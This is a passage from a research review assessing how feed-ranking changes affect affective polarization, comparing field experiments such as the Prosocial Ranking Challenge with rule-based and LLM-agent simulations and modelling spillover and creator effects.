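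Stray and colleagues also report that trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. However, 0 on the survey's scale meant that most people can be trusted, and 100 meant that "you can't be too careful". The paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. If the researchers didn't reverse it, the positive coefficient they published means that trust fell.

### The people who left

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Everyone had at least 14 days without re-ranking at the start, so the new feeds can't have caused anyone to leave in the first week, and the comparison between groups should still be fair. But the results apply to unusually patient people. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to find them, and 62% of the sample leaned Democratic.

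Later dropout is more worrying because it happened after treatment began. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, while the preregistration had allowed for up to 12,000. About 53% of the sample completed at least one of the two later surveys. Change can't be measured for people who answered only the first survey, so the polarization result depends on roughly 5,000 of the 9,386 participants.

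Stray and colleagues found that treated and untreated people completed the later surveys at nearly the same rate, and that the same kinds of people did so in both groups. This is reassuring, though they could only check traits they had measured. The rates could still match if Add News had driven away people who hate the other party while a different kind of person left the control group.

### Why the researchers pooled the rankings

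Each ranking had only about 1,300 to 1,450 users, so an effect on polarization had to reach about 0.035 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Pooling the rankings lowered this threshold to about 0.024. Stray and colleagues had planned the pooling in advance, and they asked whether changes designed by informed researchers can reduce polarization at all.

A yes to that question doesn't show that any particular ranking works. The estimates for individual rankings range from −0.011 to −0.044, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a blog post about the results, says the experiment was too small to tell the rankings apart. The result for Add News was statistically significant and the result for Diverse Approval wasn't, but that doesn't show that Add News works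 and Diverse Approval doesn't.

All five rankings share one control group, so the fact that all five estimates are negative is weaker evidence that many algorithms might work than the post suggests. If the control group happened to become slightly more polarized for other reasons, all five rankings would look beneficial.

The study also risks false positives because its preregistration listed ten primary outcomes. If no ranking had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. A simple correction for ten outcomes requires a P value below 0.005. The decline in user experience meets that threshold, with a P value of about 0.002, so it is better supported statistically than the polarization benefit, which has a P value of about 0.02 and does not.

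That correction may be too strict for polarization, which four of the five rankings were designed to reduce. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues also gives some independent reason to expect an effect. The reduction is probably real, but the estimate of its exact size is unreliable.

### Do shifts this small matter?

The average gap in the sample was about 40 degrees, so a change of 1.5 degrees closes less than 4% of it. Stray and colleagues compare this change with the gap's long-run widening and with the results of two earlier experiments. In one, people subscribed to opposing news on Facebook, which narrowed the gap by 0.96 degrees. In the other, Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of 2.1 degrees.

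The second comparison is misleading because Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, about half of the narrowing came from people cooling towards their own party. If the thermometer ratings followed the same split, people warmed to the other party by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect on X, even though the treatment lasted far longer. The effect on X may have been larger because participants had their feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day and many saw a lot of politics.

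The blog post argues that the result also matters because a platform can leave a ranking on indefinitely. One-off interventions, such as a conversation or a video, reduce polarization by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect wears off. The post also calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent, which the experiment doesn't establish. The main estimate combines the election and inauguration surveys, so it can't show whether the effect grew or faded between them, and nobody measured the effect after the rankings stopped.

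The researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, which seems plausible, partly because it would then reach phones. If changing a few minutes of desktop use a day really narrowed the gap by 1.5 degrees, changing everything people see might narrow it considerably more. But an effect that large from so little exposure is also a reason to replicate the study.

### Why hostile content may matter more than order

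Switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization in the Meta experiments or on X. Piccardi and colleagues argue that this change is more diffuse because it doesn't target the content most likely to polarize. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced incivility but added more political and untrustworthy posts, and these effects may have cancelled each other out.

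Switching to a chronological feed also reduced exposure to hostility much less than re-ranking by content did. It cut uncivil posts on Facebook by about 1.4 per 100, while Piccardi and colleagues cut the number of hostile posts people saw on X by nearly 10 per 100 by moving them down the feed. The studies used different definitions, so this comparison is rough. On X, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that tweets picked by the engagement-based algorithm expressed more animosity towards the other side than those in a chronological feed, but only by 0.24 standard deviations. People who switch to a chronological feed still see hostile posts from the accounts they follow.

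The calming effect of a chronological feed depends on the algorithm it replaces. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three custom feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers could write the algorithms themselves. Their engagement-based feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, though they didn't post, like or share differently.

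The third feed demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts. It showed users less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based feed did, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by contrast, users' experience got worse, mostly because of rankings that added unfamiliar posts.

Outside experts disagreed about how the X result fits with the Meta experiments. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello said it appears to contradict them. Walter Quattrociocchi, who also studies social media, said it helps reconcile the mixed evidence, because changing people's ideological exposure often does little while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. Quattrociocchi's interpretation seems better because the experiments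 changed different things. The numbers also don't clearly conflict, at least on X, where the test of switching the algorithm on could have missed a change of about 1.5 degrees.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge offers mixed support for the idea that hostility in feeds drives polarization. Promoting constructive posts reduced polarization by 0.015 standard deviations. Doing this while also demoting hostile posts reduced it by 0.042, as expected if hostility matters, but the difference could be due to chance. The largest estimated reduction came from Add News, which didn't target hostile posts. Inserting news pushes other posts further down, but news made up only 15% of the feed, so it can't have diluted the hostility by much.

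## Do simulations and field experiments reach the same conclusions?

Simulations and field experiments give fairly similar results for how a ranking change affects what people click on. Their results differ for opinions, which shift much more in many rule-based simulations than in real people. For most ranking changes, nobody can tell whether the results agree, because the simulation and the experiment measured different outcomes.

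| Change | Simulated conclusion | Field result | Outcome measured in each | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Attention spreads more evenly, segregation persists, and extremity matters more for popularity | Less time on Facebook and Instagram; no detectable effect on attitudes there or on X | Simulation: follows and reposts. Field: exposure, time and attitudes | Mostly not comparable |
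| More cross-party or less like-minded exposure | Rule-based agents converge or split, depending on the influence rule; LLM agents barely change whom they follow | No detectable effect from cutting like-minded posts; following the other side moved Republicans slightly right on Twitter and slightly warmed feelings on Facebook | Rule-based: opinions. LLM: follows and reposts. Field: attitudes | Rule-based effects too large; LLM result not comparable |
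| Bridging by a post's text | More cross-party ties; extreme users lose most of their advantage | Small, statistically insignificant fall in affective polarization | Simulation: follows and reposts. Field: feelings | Both favourable, but not comparable |
| Bridging by cross-party approval | Less toxicity and many more comments across party lines | No detectable effect on affective polarization; less time on X | Simulation: toxicity and contact. Field: feelings and time | Not comparable |
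| Slanted or extremizing recommendations | Clicks and opinions become more extreme | Clicks shift; opinions mostly don't | Clicks and opinions in both | Agree on clicks, disagree on opinions |

The simulations and experiments disagree most clearly in the last row, although those experiments ran on purpose-built websites rather than platforms people already used. On X, demoting hostile posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two degrees, but none of these simulations tested that change.

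Simulations and field experiments on chronological feeds share only one outcome, whom people follow, and their results seem to conflict. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, a chronological feed strengthened the link between how extreme users were and how many followers they had. On X, however, the algorithmic feed gained followers for conservative activists, according to Nature Asia.

This may not be a real contradiction. The simulated algorithm promoted posts that many agents had reposted, whereas X's algorithm predicts what each user will engage with. The simulated network also grew from nothing under a single feed, while people on X had already chosen accounts to follow, in some cases hundreds. Activists also aren't necessarily extreme partisans by the simulation's measure.

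The simulation and the field experiment agree more closely on cross-party exposure, at least for behaviour. When Larooij and Törnberg boosted posts from political opponents, the agents still engaged mainly with their own side, much as Facebook users engaged more with the like-minded posts that remained in their feeds. The simulation has no result on feelings to compare with the Facebook experiment's.

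### The nearest matched pair

The simulation by Larooij and Törnberg and the field experiment by Stray and colleagues, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, are the most closely matched pair. Both used the bridging attributes of Google's Perspective API, a set of classifiers that score text for traits such as compassion and reasoning. In the simulation, the scores helped determine which five posts by strangers each agent saw. In the Uprank Bridging arm of the field experiment, they determined the order of comments and of the 30 to 50 posts that the platform had already picked.

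The simulated feed raised the share of follower ties that crossed party lines from about 8% to 13%. The real feed reduced affective polarization by 0.015 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. To compare the two results, a researcher would need to know how much following more accounts from the other party changes people's feelings toward it, such as how much warmer Democrats become toward Republicans when five more of every hundred accounts they follow belong to Republicans.

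No one has established such a rate, or even whether it is positive or negative. The sign depends on how people react to posts from the other side, and the rule-based models differ on this. The simulation can't provide the rate either, because its agents' feelings about the parties never change.

The simulated network's shift toward cross-party ties came mostly from agents losing ties within their own party. With the bridging feed, agents chose to follow someone in 64% of cases, down from 74%, and the average number of followers fell from 6.9 to 5.9. Based on these averages and the shares above, each agent gained roughly 0.2 cross-party ties on average and lost about 1.2 ties within its own party. The operators of a real platform might interpret this decline as users losing interest.

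Other differences would remain even if both studies measured the same outcomes. Language models wrote the simulated posts, so the classifiers may have sorted them differently from human posts. All 500 agents got the new feed, while the 1,312 people in the real arm got it only on their computers. Stray and colleagues recorded likes and shares, so someone could check whether people in that arm shared more posts from the other party. That measure would be much closer to the one used in the simulation.

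The other bridging pair, Törnberg and colleagues' 2023 simulation and the Diverse Approval arm, has the same problem. Stray and colleagues cite the simulation among the work suggesting that alternative algorithms could reduce polarization. But the simulation measured toxicity and contact between parties, so the idea that more contact would reduce polarization was an inference.

### Conclusions follow the method

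Reviews that sort findings by method show the same split on a larger scale. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) classified 144 articles, 53 of them on social media. It lists ten simulations and five controlled experiments on polarization. According to its summaries, recommendations increased polarization in at least one setting of every simulation, while none of the experiments found a significant overall effect.

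Four of those experiments are the three Meta studies and the one on a copy of YouTube. In the fifth, Ludwig and colleagues gave 750 people different news recommenders. The recommenders made no significant difference overall, but prolonged use of one that favoured negative news increased affective polarization. This is consistent with the evidence that hostile content matters more than the order of posts.

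The survey's discussion nevertheless says that polarization emerges "consistently in all studies and platforms", which its own summaries of the experiments contradict. The confusion may come from how the survey classifies articles. It lists a study under an outcome if the study investigated that outcome, whatever the result. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources appears under both polarization and echo chambers, although it found no shift towards either. The count of 18 studies under polarization therefore doesn't show how many found it.

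Simulation results also differ from one another. De Marzo and colleagues compared two common recommenders and found that only one polarized the population. Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet found that when agents had a strong bias towards similar opinions, they polarized less with recommendations than without them, because the recommendations introduced them to a wider range of people.

Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, found a similar pattern in 129 studies. Computational studies, and those that measure how much people connect with similar others, often support the idea that social media creates echo chambers. Surveys, and studies of what people see across all their media, tend to challenge it. An earlier review of 55 studies, by Terren and Borge, found that studies using records of online behaviour showed echo chambers, while those using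 people's own reports did not.

So results conflict between different ways of observing real people, as well as between simulations and reality. Hartmann and colleagues add that studies with negative findings are probably harder to publish. This might affect simulations even more, because a model in which nothing happens is easier to abandon than a three-month experiment on Facebook.

### Why simulated opinions move further

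Many rule-based models assume that a post has a strong influence on its reader, and small assumptions of this kind add up quickly. On a rough estimate, the Facebook experiment replaced six like-minded political posts a day, or 540 over 90 days. Suppose each replacement moved the reader 1% of the remaining distance towards some other position, and nothing pulled the reader back. The share of the original distance left at the end would be

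$$0.99^{540}\approx 0.004$$

The reader would have covered more than 99% of the distance. To cover only 5%, the reader would have to move by about 0.01% per post. The earlier bounded-confidence example used 50%. A modeller can't assume that a 1% effect is cautious just because it looks small.

The condition that nothing pulls the reader back is a second strong assumption. In the model by Sîrbu and colleagues that Pappalardo and colleagues describe, any agent can meet any other, and the recommender makes meetings between similar agents more likely. The agents have no television, family or memories of earlier elections. If opinions settle at a weighted average of everything that influences them, then

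$$\Delta x=\varphi\,\Delta f$$

where $\Delta f$ is the change in the feed's average position, $\varphi$ is the feed's share of all influence on the person and $\Delta x$ is the eventual change in opinion. If a new ranking moves the feed by 10 points and the feed is the only influence, the opinion also moves by 10 points. If the feed supplies a tenth of the influence, the opinion moves by one point, which a field experiment might well miss.

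Simulated interventions also tend to be drastic. Larooij and Törnberg claim that the effects of theirs are upper bounds, but this holds only if a stronger change always has a stronger effect in the same direction. In simulations by Peralta and colleagues, an algorithm that hid many opposing opinions caused polarization, while one that hid fewer encouraged consensus when agents interacted in pairs or small groups. A company that adopted a milder version of a simulated intervention might therefore get the opposite effect.

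The simulated users can be just as idealized. Larooij and Törnberg's agents posted or reposted at practically every turn, and they reposted about one in twenty of the posts they saw. Real users on most platforms engage in any way with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts. The agents also acted whenever the program prompted them, so they couldn't spend less time on the platform. The simulation therefore could not have predicted the drop in time spent that was one of the clearest effects of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram.

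### Do people engage with what they agree with?

Most simulated filter bubbles depend on the assumption that people engage with posts they agree with. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) partly tested this assumption in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they collected the algorithmic "For You" feeds of 715 American X users and the posts available from accounts those users followed. A language model trained on human ratings scored each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring.

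They then compared three rankings of these values: how important each was to the user, how often it appeared in posts from followed accounts, and how much the algorithm favoured posts that expressed it. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical, and −1 that they were reversed. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but of −0.15 with the values the algorithm favoured. The algorithm therefore tended to favour posts expressing values that users considered less important, even though users had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values.

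The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring.

In the study, likes matched users' values, with correlations of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans. Reposts matched them more closely, at 0.41 and 0.28, while replies showed almost no correlation, at −0.07 and 0.06. Stanford University (2026) therefore overstates the finding when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

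Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Epstein and colleagues note that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. They suggest that Democrats reply to posts that conflict with their values, so the algorithm shows them more such posts, and they reply to those too.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Sharing a value is also different from agreeing politically. For example, a post that demands tougher border security and one that mocks the demand might both be about security.

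The earlier study of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, supports the same conclusion with a more direct measure. People tended to like the political tweets chosen by the algorithm less than those in a chronological feed, even though Twitter's internal tests showed that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform.

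The assumption therefore seems reasonable for likes and reposts but doubtful for replies. This is a problem for simulations without replies, such as Larooij and Törnberg's. A ranking algorithm that learns only from reposts learns what people endorse, whereas X's also learns what provokes them. The platform in the 2023 simulation was older and simpler, but it was probably more realistic in this respect because it allowed comments, and agents pushed posts up the feed by replying to them angrily.

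Assumptions about what users choose can also explain conflicts between other kinds of evidence. Some audits of YouTube with automated accounts have found that recommendations amplify problematic videos, while records of real viewing suggest that recommendations aren't the main reason people watch them. In simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, agents that blindly followed recommendations saw extreme content more often than agents that chose according to their own tastes. An audit whose accounts click whatever comes next may accurately measure where YouTube's recommendations lead, even if few real viewers follow them that far.

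### When agreement means little

Agreement between a simulation and an experiment may be weak evidence that the simulation is useful if most ranking changes do almost nothing. Suppose that 80 of 100 possible changes have a negligible effect on polarization and 20 have a real one. A simulation that always predicts a negligible effect is right 80 times, even though it contains no information about ranking. Another simulation detects 15 of the 20 real effects but wrongly predicts an effect for 20 of the other 80 changes. It is right only 75 times but is far more useful, because when it predicts an effect, there is a 43% chance that the effect is real, compared with 20% for a change picked at random.

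Very different predictions can also be consistent with a finding of no detectable effect. The experiment on X could not rule out changes of up to about 1.5 degrees in affective polarization, so simulations that predict a fall of one degree, no change or a rise of one degree would all be consistent with its result. Those predictions have very different implications for a platform.

Agreement between a simulation and field experiments is also weaker evidence when the modellers already knew the field results. Larooij and Törnberg cite the Meta experiment on chronological feeds and the Twitter experiment in which people followed opposing accounts, and say that their weak result for cross-party exposure echoes earlier findings. That result may be correct, but they already knew roughly what to expect. Modellers make dozens of choices about prompts, feeds and measures, and it is natural to keep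 adjusting a model that gives strange results and to stop when the results look sensible. This can produce agreement without any dishonesty.

Online shopping is another example. In a simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, recommendations led individuals to buy a wider range of products, while total sales became concentrated in fewer products. Lee and Hosanagar had already found the same pattern in a field experiment on film sales at a large North American retailer. But Barlacchi and colleagues also cite studies in which recommendations narrowed individual choices. When real results conflict, a simulation can match some of them whatever result it produces.

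The simulation and field experiment on text-based bridging avoid the timing problem. Larooij and Törnberg published their simulation in August 2025, and Stray and colleagues published their field results in March 2026, so the modellers probably hadn't seen those results. The simulation could have counted as a forecast, but it didn't predict how people would feel.

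## What do field experiments on ranking fail to measure?

Field experiments on ranking don't measure what would happen if a platform permanently changed everyone's feed. Many simulations model exactly that, so a simulation can disagree with an experiment without being wrong. How far their results can differ depends largely on how much users influence one another and how the people who write posts react to the change.

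### A simple model of spillover

Suppose a new ranking narrows the thermometer gap of the people who use it, and that people's feelings also depend partly on the feelings of those around them. One way to write this is

$$y_i = a + d\,T_i + r\,\bar{y}$$

Here $y_i$ is person $i$'s gap, $a$ is a constant, and $T_i$ is 1 if the person has the new ranking and 0 if not. $\bar{y}$ is the average gap among everyone else, $d$ is the direct effect of the ranking, and $r$ is the share of any change in other people's feelings that a person picks up. This kind of equation is called the linear-in-means model. *Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data* (2026) describes it as the standard one in research on how peers affect one another. *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (2018) uses a version of it to estimate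 the effect of treating everyone.

In an experiment on scattered individuals, the treated and the untreated live among the same people. The term $r\bar{y}$ is therefore the same for both groups, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's, leaving $d$.

If everyone gets the new ranking, the average itself moves. Call its total change $\Delta$. Each person changes by $d$ directly and by $r\Delta$ in response to everyone else, so $\Delta = d + r\Delta$, and

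$$\Delta=\frac{d}{1-r}$$

For example, let $d$ be −1.5 degrees and $r$ be 0.3. The gap first narrows by 1.5 degrees. People respond to that change in one another, which narrows the gap by a further 0.45 degrees. Their response to that narrows it by another 0.135, and so on, for a total of about 2.1 degrees. The −1.5 matches the thermometer result of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but the 0.3 is invented for illustration.

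| Value of $r$ | Result of the experiment | Effect of a full rollout |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.3 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| 0.6 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| 0.8 | −1.5 | −7.5 |

The experiment gives the same result in every row, so it can't reveal $r$. (A negative $r$ means that people react against changes in those around them.)

A researcher could in principle compare people who have many treated contacts with people who have few, but *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) points out that hardly anyone has only treated contacts when treatment is scattered. In the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, about one in 20,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users were treated. If the treated users were spread at random, a user with 300 friends had about a 1.5% chance of having a treated friend.

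Other users also affect what a treated person sees. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and reshared. The direct effect $d$ might therefore be larger if those friends had chronological feeds too.

Spillovers can be much larger than direct effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. However, a message about who has voted is designed to spread socially, and warmth towards the other party may not spread as easily.

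### Randomizing whole communities

Researchers can estimate the effect of a full rollout by assigning whole groups of connected people to the same feed. The groups might be regions, or clusters of users who interact mostly with one another. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, 2014) reports simulations in which assigning clusters greatly reduced the bias from assigning individuals separately, especially when users formed tight groups and influenced one another strongly.

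In the model above, if all influence stays inside the clusters, the difference between treated and untreated clusters is $d/(1-r)$. An ordinary test on individuals, run at the same time, gives $d$, so $r$ can be calculated from the two results. But in practice, only a share $q$ of the influence on a person comes from inside their cluster, so the difference is $d/(1-qr)$. With $q=0.4$ and the earlier numbers, the cluster experiment would show −1.7 degrees, closer to the individual result than to the −2.1 of a full rollout.

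*Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes individual-level and cluster-level tests that Facebook ran side by side. One pair of tests changed the reply buttons under Stories, which are short posts. Viewers sent about 24% fewer emoji replies. The individual-level test detected no change in the emoji replies that creators received, because every creator's audience included viewers from both the treatment and control groups. The cluster-level test detected a 6.4% drop, which is probably an underestimate because the clusters captured only about 40% of the relevant interactions.

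Experiments that assign individual users can also overstate an effect. Facebook's jobs team moved vacancies with few applicants higher in its listings and counted applications to jobs that had received none before. These applications rose by 71.8% when the team assigned individual users, but by 49.7% when it assigned whole commuting zones. In the first test, treated users had often applied to a job before control users reached it, so the control users' applications no longer counted, and the control group looked worse than it would have without the experiment.

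Cluster experiments are much less precise than experiments that randomize individuals. The margin of error in the jobs test was about 5 percentage points with individuals and 18 with commuting zones. Cluster experiments could be too imprecise for studying affective polarization. In the worked example, the effect of a full rollout differs from the individual effect by only 0.6 degrees, while the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had a margin of error of about 1.5 degrees even without clustering.

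Experiments can also vary the share of people treated in each cluster, then compare untreated people in heavily and lightly treated places. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) develops tests for such experiments. In the model, if influence stays inside each region, untreated people in a region with 80% treated would differ from those in a region with 20% treated by about 0.4 degrees, which is even harder to detect. *Causal clustering* (2023) recommends treating whole clusters to estimate the total effect, and describes varied shares as useful for separating direct effects from spillovers.

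Karrer and colleagues expect that many product changes don't need cluster designs, because the interactions between users are weak compared with the direct effect. Researchers can't assume this in advance for political attitudes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues complain that platforms have used cluster designs for their own products for years but have randomized individuals in their joint studies with academics on social effects. They also point to alternatives to randomizing individuals, including an experiment on Reddit that used its separate communities as units. Researchers have studied mental health using Facebook's early spread from college to college, which gave whole student bodies access at once, but this shows the effect of having Facebook rather than the effect of its ranking.

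### How ranking changes what people post

In the Facebook experiment, an account with 10,000 followers would have had an average of 0.5 followers in the treated group, so its owner had no reason to write differently. The treated and control groups also drew on posts by the same writers, so comparing the groups could not reveal any influence that years of ranking had had on those writers.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this is a serious omission. His commentary, which the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* published in November, describes engagement-based ranking as a "selection environment". Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. Ranking could therefore have a large effect on what there is to read even if its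 effects on individual readers are small.

There is good evidence that hostile messages get rewarded with shares. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and politicians. Posts about the opposing political side were consistently more likely to be shared than posts about the writer's own side. Mentioning opponents was associated with an increase in shares 4.8 times as large as the increase associated with negative emotional language.

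The evidence on how users learn from feedback is less consistent. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reports that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn positive feedback, even when they are inaccurate. But *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) found that negative ratings in four online news communities changed writers' later behaviour in ways that harmed the community. If writers simply learned to produce what readers approve of, negative ratings should have improved their posts.

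In William Brady's Bluesky experiment, people who used an engagement-based feed for eight weeks did not post differently. This is weak evidence against Clementson, because the experiment changed what those people read but not how other people's feeds ranked their posts, so their rewards for posting stayed roughly the same.

The jobs experiment provides the cleanest measurement of supply. Employers in the treated commuting zones were 17% more likely to post another job, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The ranking change sent applications to employers who had been getting few, and some of them apparently came back to post again. Employers and political commentators have very different motives, but the result shows that a change in ranking can alter supply within two and a half weeks.

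The evidence on political posts is observational. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected 193 million posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. They used earlier trends to forecast what would have been posted without three changes to Facebook's ranking, and compared the forecasts with what was actually posted. After the January 2018 change, which favoured "meaningful social interactions" and demoted posts from pages, the political share of posts was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth. A 15.5% increase on a share of 18%, the average over the whole period, would take it to about 21%.

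The number of political posts hardly changed, so their share rose because there were fewer posts about everything else. Zaman and colleagues' data record what pages and groups posted, whether or not anyone saw it, so the result seems to be about supply, although they describe it as Facebook filtering non-political posts out of people's feeds. Perhaps pages about hobbies and entertainment lost their audience and posted less. That would be a supply effect, but Clementson's argument suggests a different one, in which writers learn to post more of what gets rewarded.

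Zaman and colleagues had no control group, and elections and the pandemic fell within the years they studied. Their estimates also overlap in time. They attribute a 9.1% rise in the political share after four years to Facebook's June 2016 change, but by then the 2018 change had been running for more than two years. They treat their results as evidence of the direction of the effects, not their precise size.

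Creators could strengthen or weaken the effect of a new ranking. Under a bridging-based ranking, some might write more considerately, while others might learn which phrases score well for compassion and keep insulting their opponents. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) cites work on YouTube reporting that creators try to please algorithms they don't understand. If changes in what creators post move everyone's gap by a further $s$, the full effect becomes $(d+s)/(1-r)$. With the earlier numbers, the full effect is −2.9 degrees if $s=-0.5$ and −0.7 degrees if $s=1$.

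Measuring $s$ requires an experiment in which most of a creator's audience gets the same ranking. LinkedIn has tried this by building clusters around individual creators. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that some spillover remains and that the creators in these clusters tend to be unrepresentative.

### Slow effects, small groups and changing platforms

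An effect that builds up slowly will look small in a short experiment. Suppose a new feed would eventually narrow the gap by 1.5 degrees, with 10% of the remaining change happening each month. After three months the gap would have narrowed by only 0.4 degrees. Habituation can make a short experiment overstate the lasting effect, because people may react strongly to an unfamiliar feed and then get used to it.

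Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured settled effects, because users take about three months to adjust to platform changes and their participants had used the new feeds for that long. This is plausible for the participants' own habits, but it can't be true of the platform as a whole, because the participants' contacts and the people who wrote the posts weren't given the new feeds.

Removing an algorithm or a type of content may also not reverse the effects it has already had. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. They would barely lose any fluency, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on had effects that switching it off did not reverse, which fits this concern. However, Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of reducing like-minded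 content varied with how long people had been on Facebook. That is weak evidence against effects that build up slowly, because almost everyone in the study may have been exposed for years.

Field experiments also miss effects on small groups. A review summarized in Gardiner's *Examining Media Coverage of Misinformation* concluded that typical users see very little misinformation, while extreme communities seek it out and see a lot. A group that makes up one in 10,000 of Facebook's monthly American users has about 23,000 members, but an experiment the size of Nyhan and colleagues' would include about two of them. Researchers have looked at less extreme cases. A trial published in July 2026 cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026). After three months, the reduction had no measurable effect on beliefs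 or polarization, even among the participants who had previously seen the most misinformation.

Platforms also change while researchers are studying them. The emergency measures that Bagchi and colleagues identified altered the control feed in one of the Meta experiments. In another, a technical fault let more like-minded posts through to the treated group on 2 and 3 November 2020, the day before the election and election day. Two days out of three months can't have changed the result much. More importantly, an experiment tests a ranking algorithm as it was at the time, and the company may have replaced it before the results are published.

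### What does a null result show?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the many null results in this field may come from designs that bias estimates towards zero. They accept that experiments can also overestimate effects, as the jobs test did, but expect underestimates to be more common.

In the simple model, spillover multiplies the direct effect, so it can't produce any effect if the direct effect is zero. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out direct effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. For a full rollout to have an effect of 0.3, $r$ would have to be at least 0.6, meaning that people adopt 60% of any change in the feelings of those around them. If the direct effect were 0.03, $r$ would have to be 0.9. Changes in supply and effects from years of past use are more serious objections, because they could matter even if the direct effect were zero.

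Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is also some evidence against the view that treating scattered individuals hides effects. They too changed the feeds of scattered individuals, and they found a shift of about two degrees over ten days. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reply that this treatment acted directly on the hostile posts, so other people's feeds could dilute it less. They may be right, but their reply also suggests that experiments on individuals can detect an effect when the treatment targets the right content.

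A null result from an insensitive experiment is still some evidence against a large effect. Suppose someone thinks a full rollout is equally likely to have a large effect or a negligible one. Suppose also that the experiment would certainly find nothing if the effect were negligible, and would miss a large effect 60% of the time. After a null result, their probability of a large effect should fall from 50% to about 38%. The gaps in what experiments measure are a reason to lower that probability by less, not to raise it.

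A simulation of a full rollout can also be wrong, because it needs values for $r$, for the response of creators and for how quickly effects build up or fade, and for political feelings these are mostly unmeasured. Simulations with LLM agents have the same problem. The language model and the prompt determine how strongly the agents respond to one another, and nobody has chosen that strength or checked it against people. Zaman and colleagues suggest using simulated users to ask how the 2018 change would have played out with a younger population. The answer would depend heavily on how the simulated pages reacted to losing their audience, which the researchers' data can only roughly indicate.

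A modeller can check whether these gaps explain a disagreement between a simulation and an experiment by giving the new ranking to only a few simulated users, for the same simulated period as the experiment. If those users still change far more than the real participants did, spillover and creators' reactions can't be the reason.

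## How accurately do simulated users predict measured effects?

In tests that compared simulated treatment effects with effects measured on real people, simulated users usually got the direction of an effect right but often got its size badly wrong, and most of the errors were overestimates. The tests covered clicks, news engagement, voting and survey answers, but not the effect of a ranking change on affective polarization.

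### Clicks on marketing banners

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) tried to reproduce the known results of 67 marketing tests from a large online shop. Each test compared the click rates of two versions of an item such as a banner. For each test, the researchers created one agent for each of 1,000 customers who had taken part. A general-purpose language model received the customer's profile and one version, then predicted whether the customer would click. The researchers showed every agent both versions, in random order.

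Hut and Masoero split the error of such a forecast into two parts:

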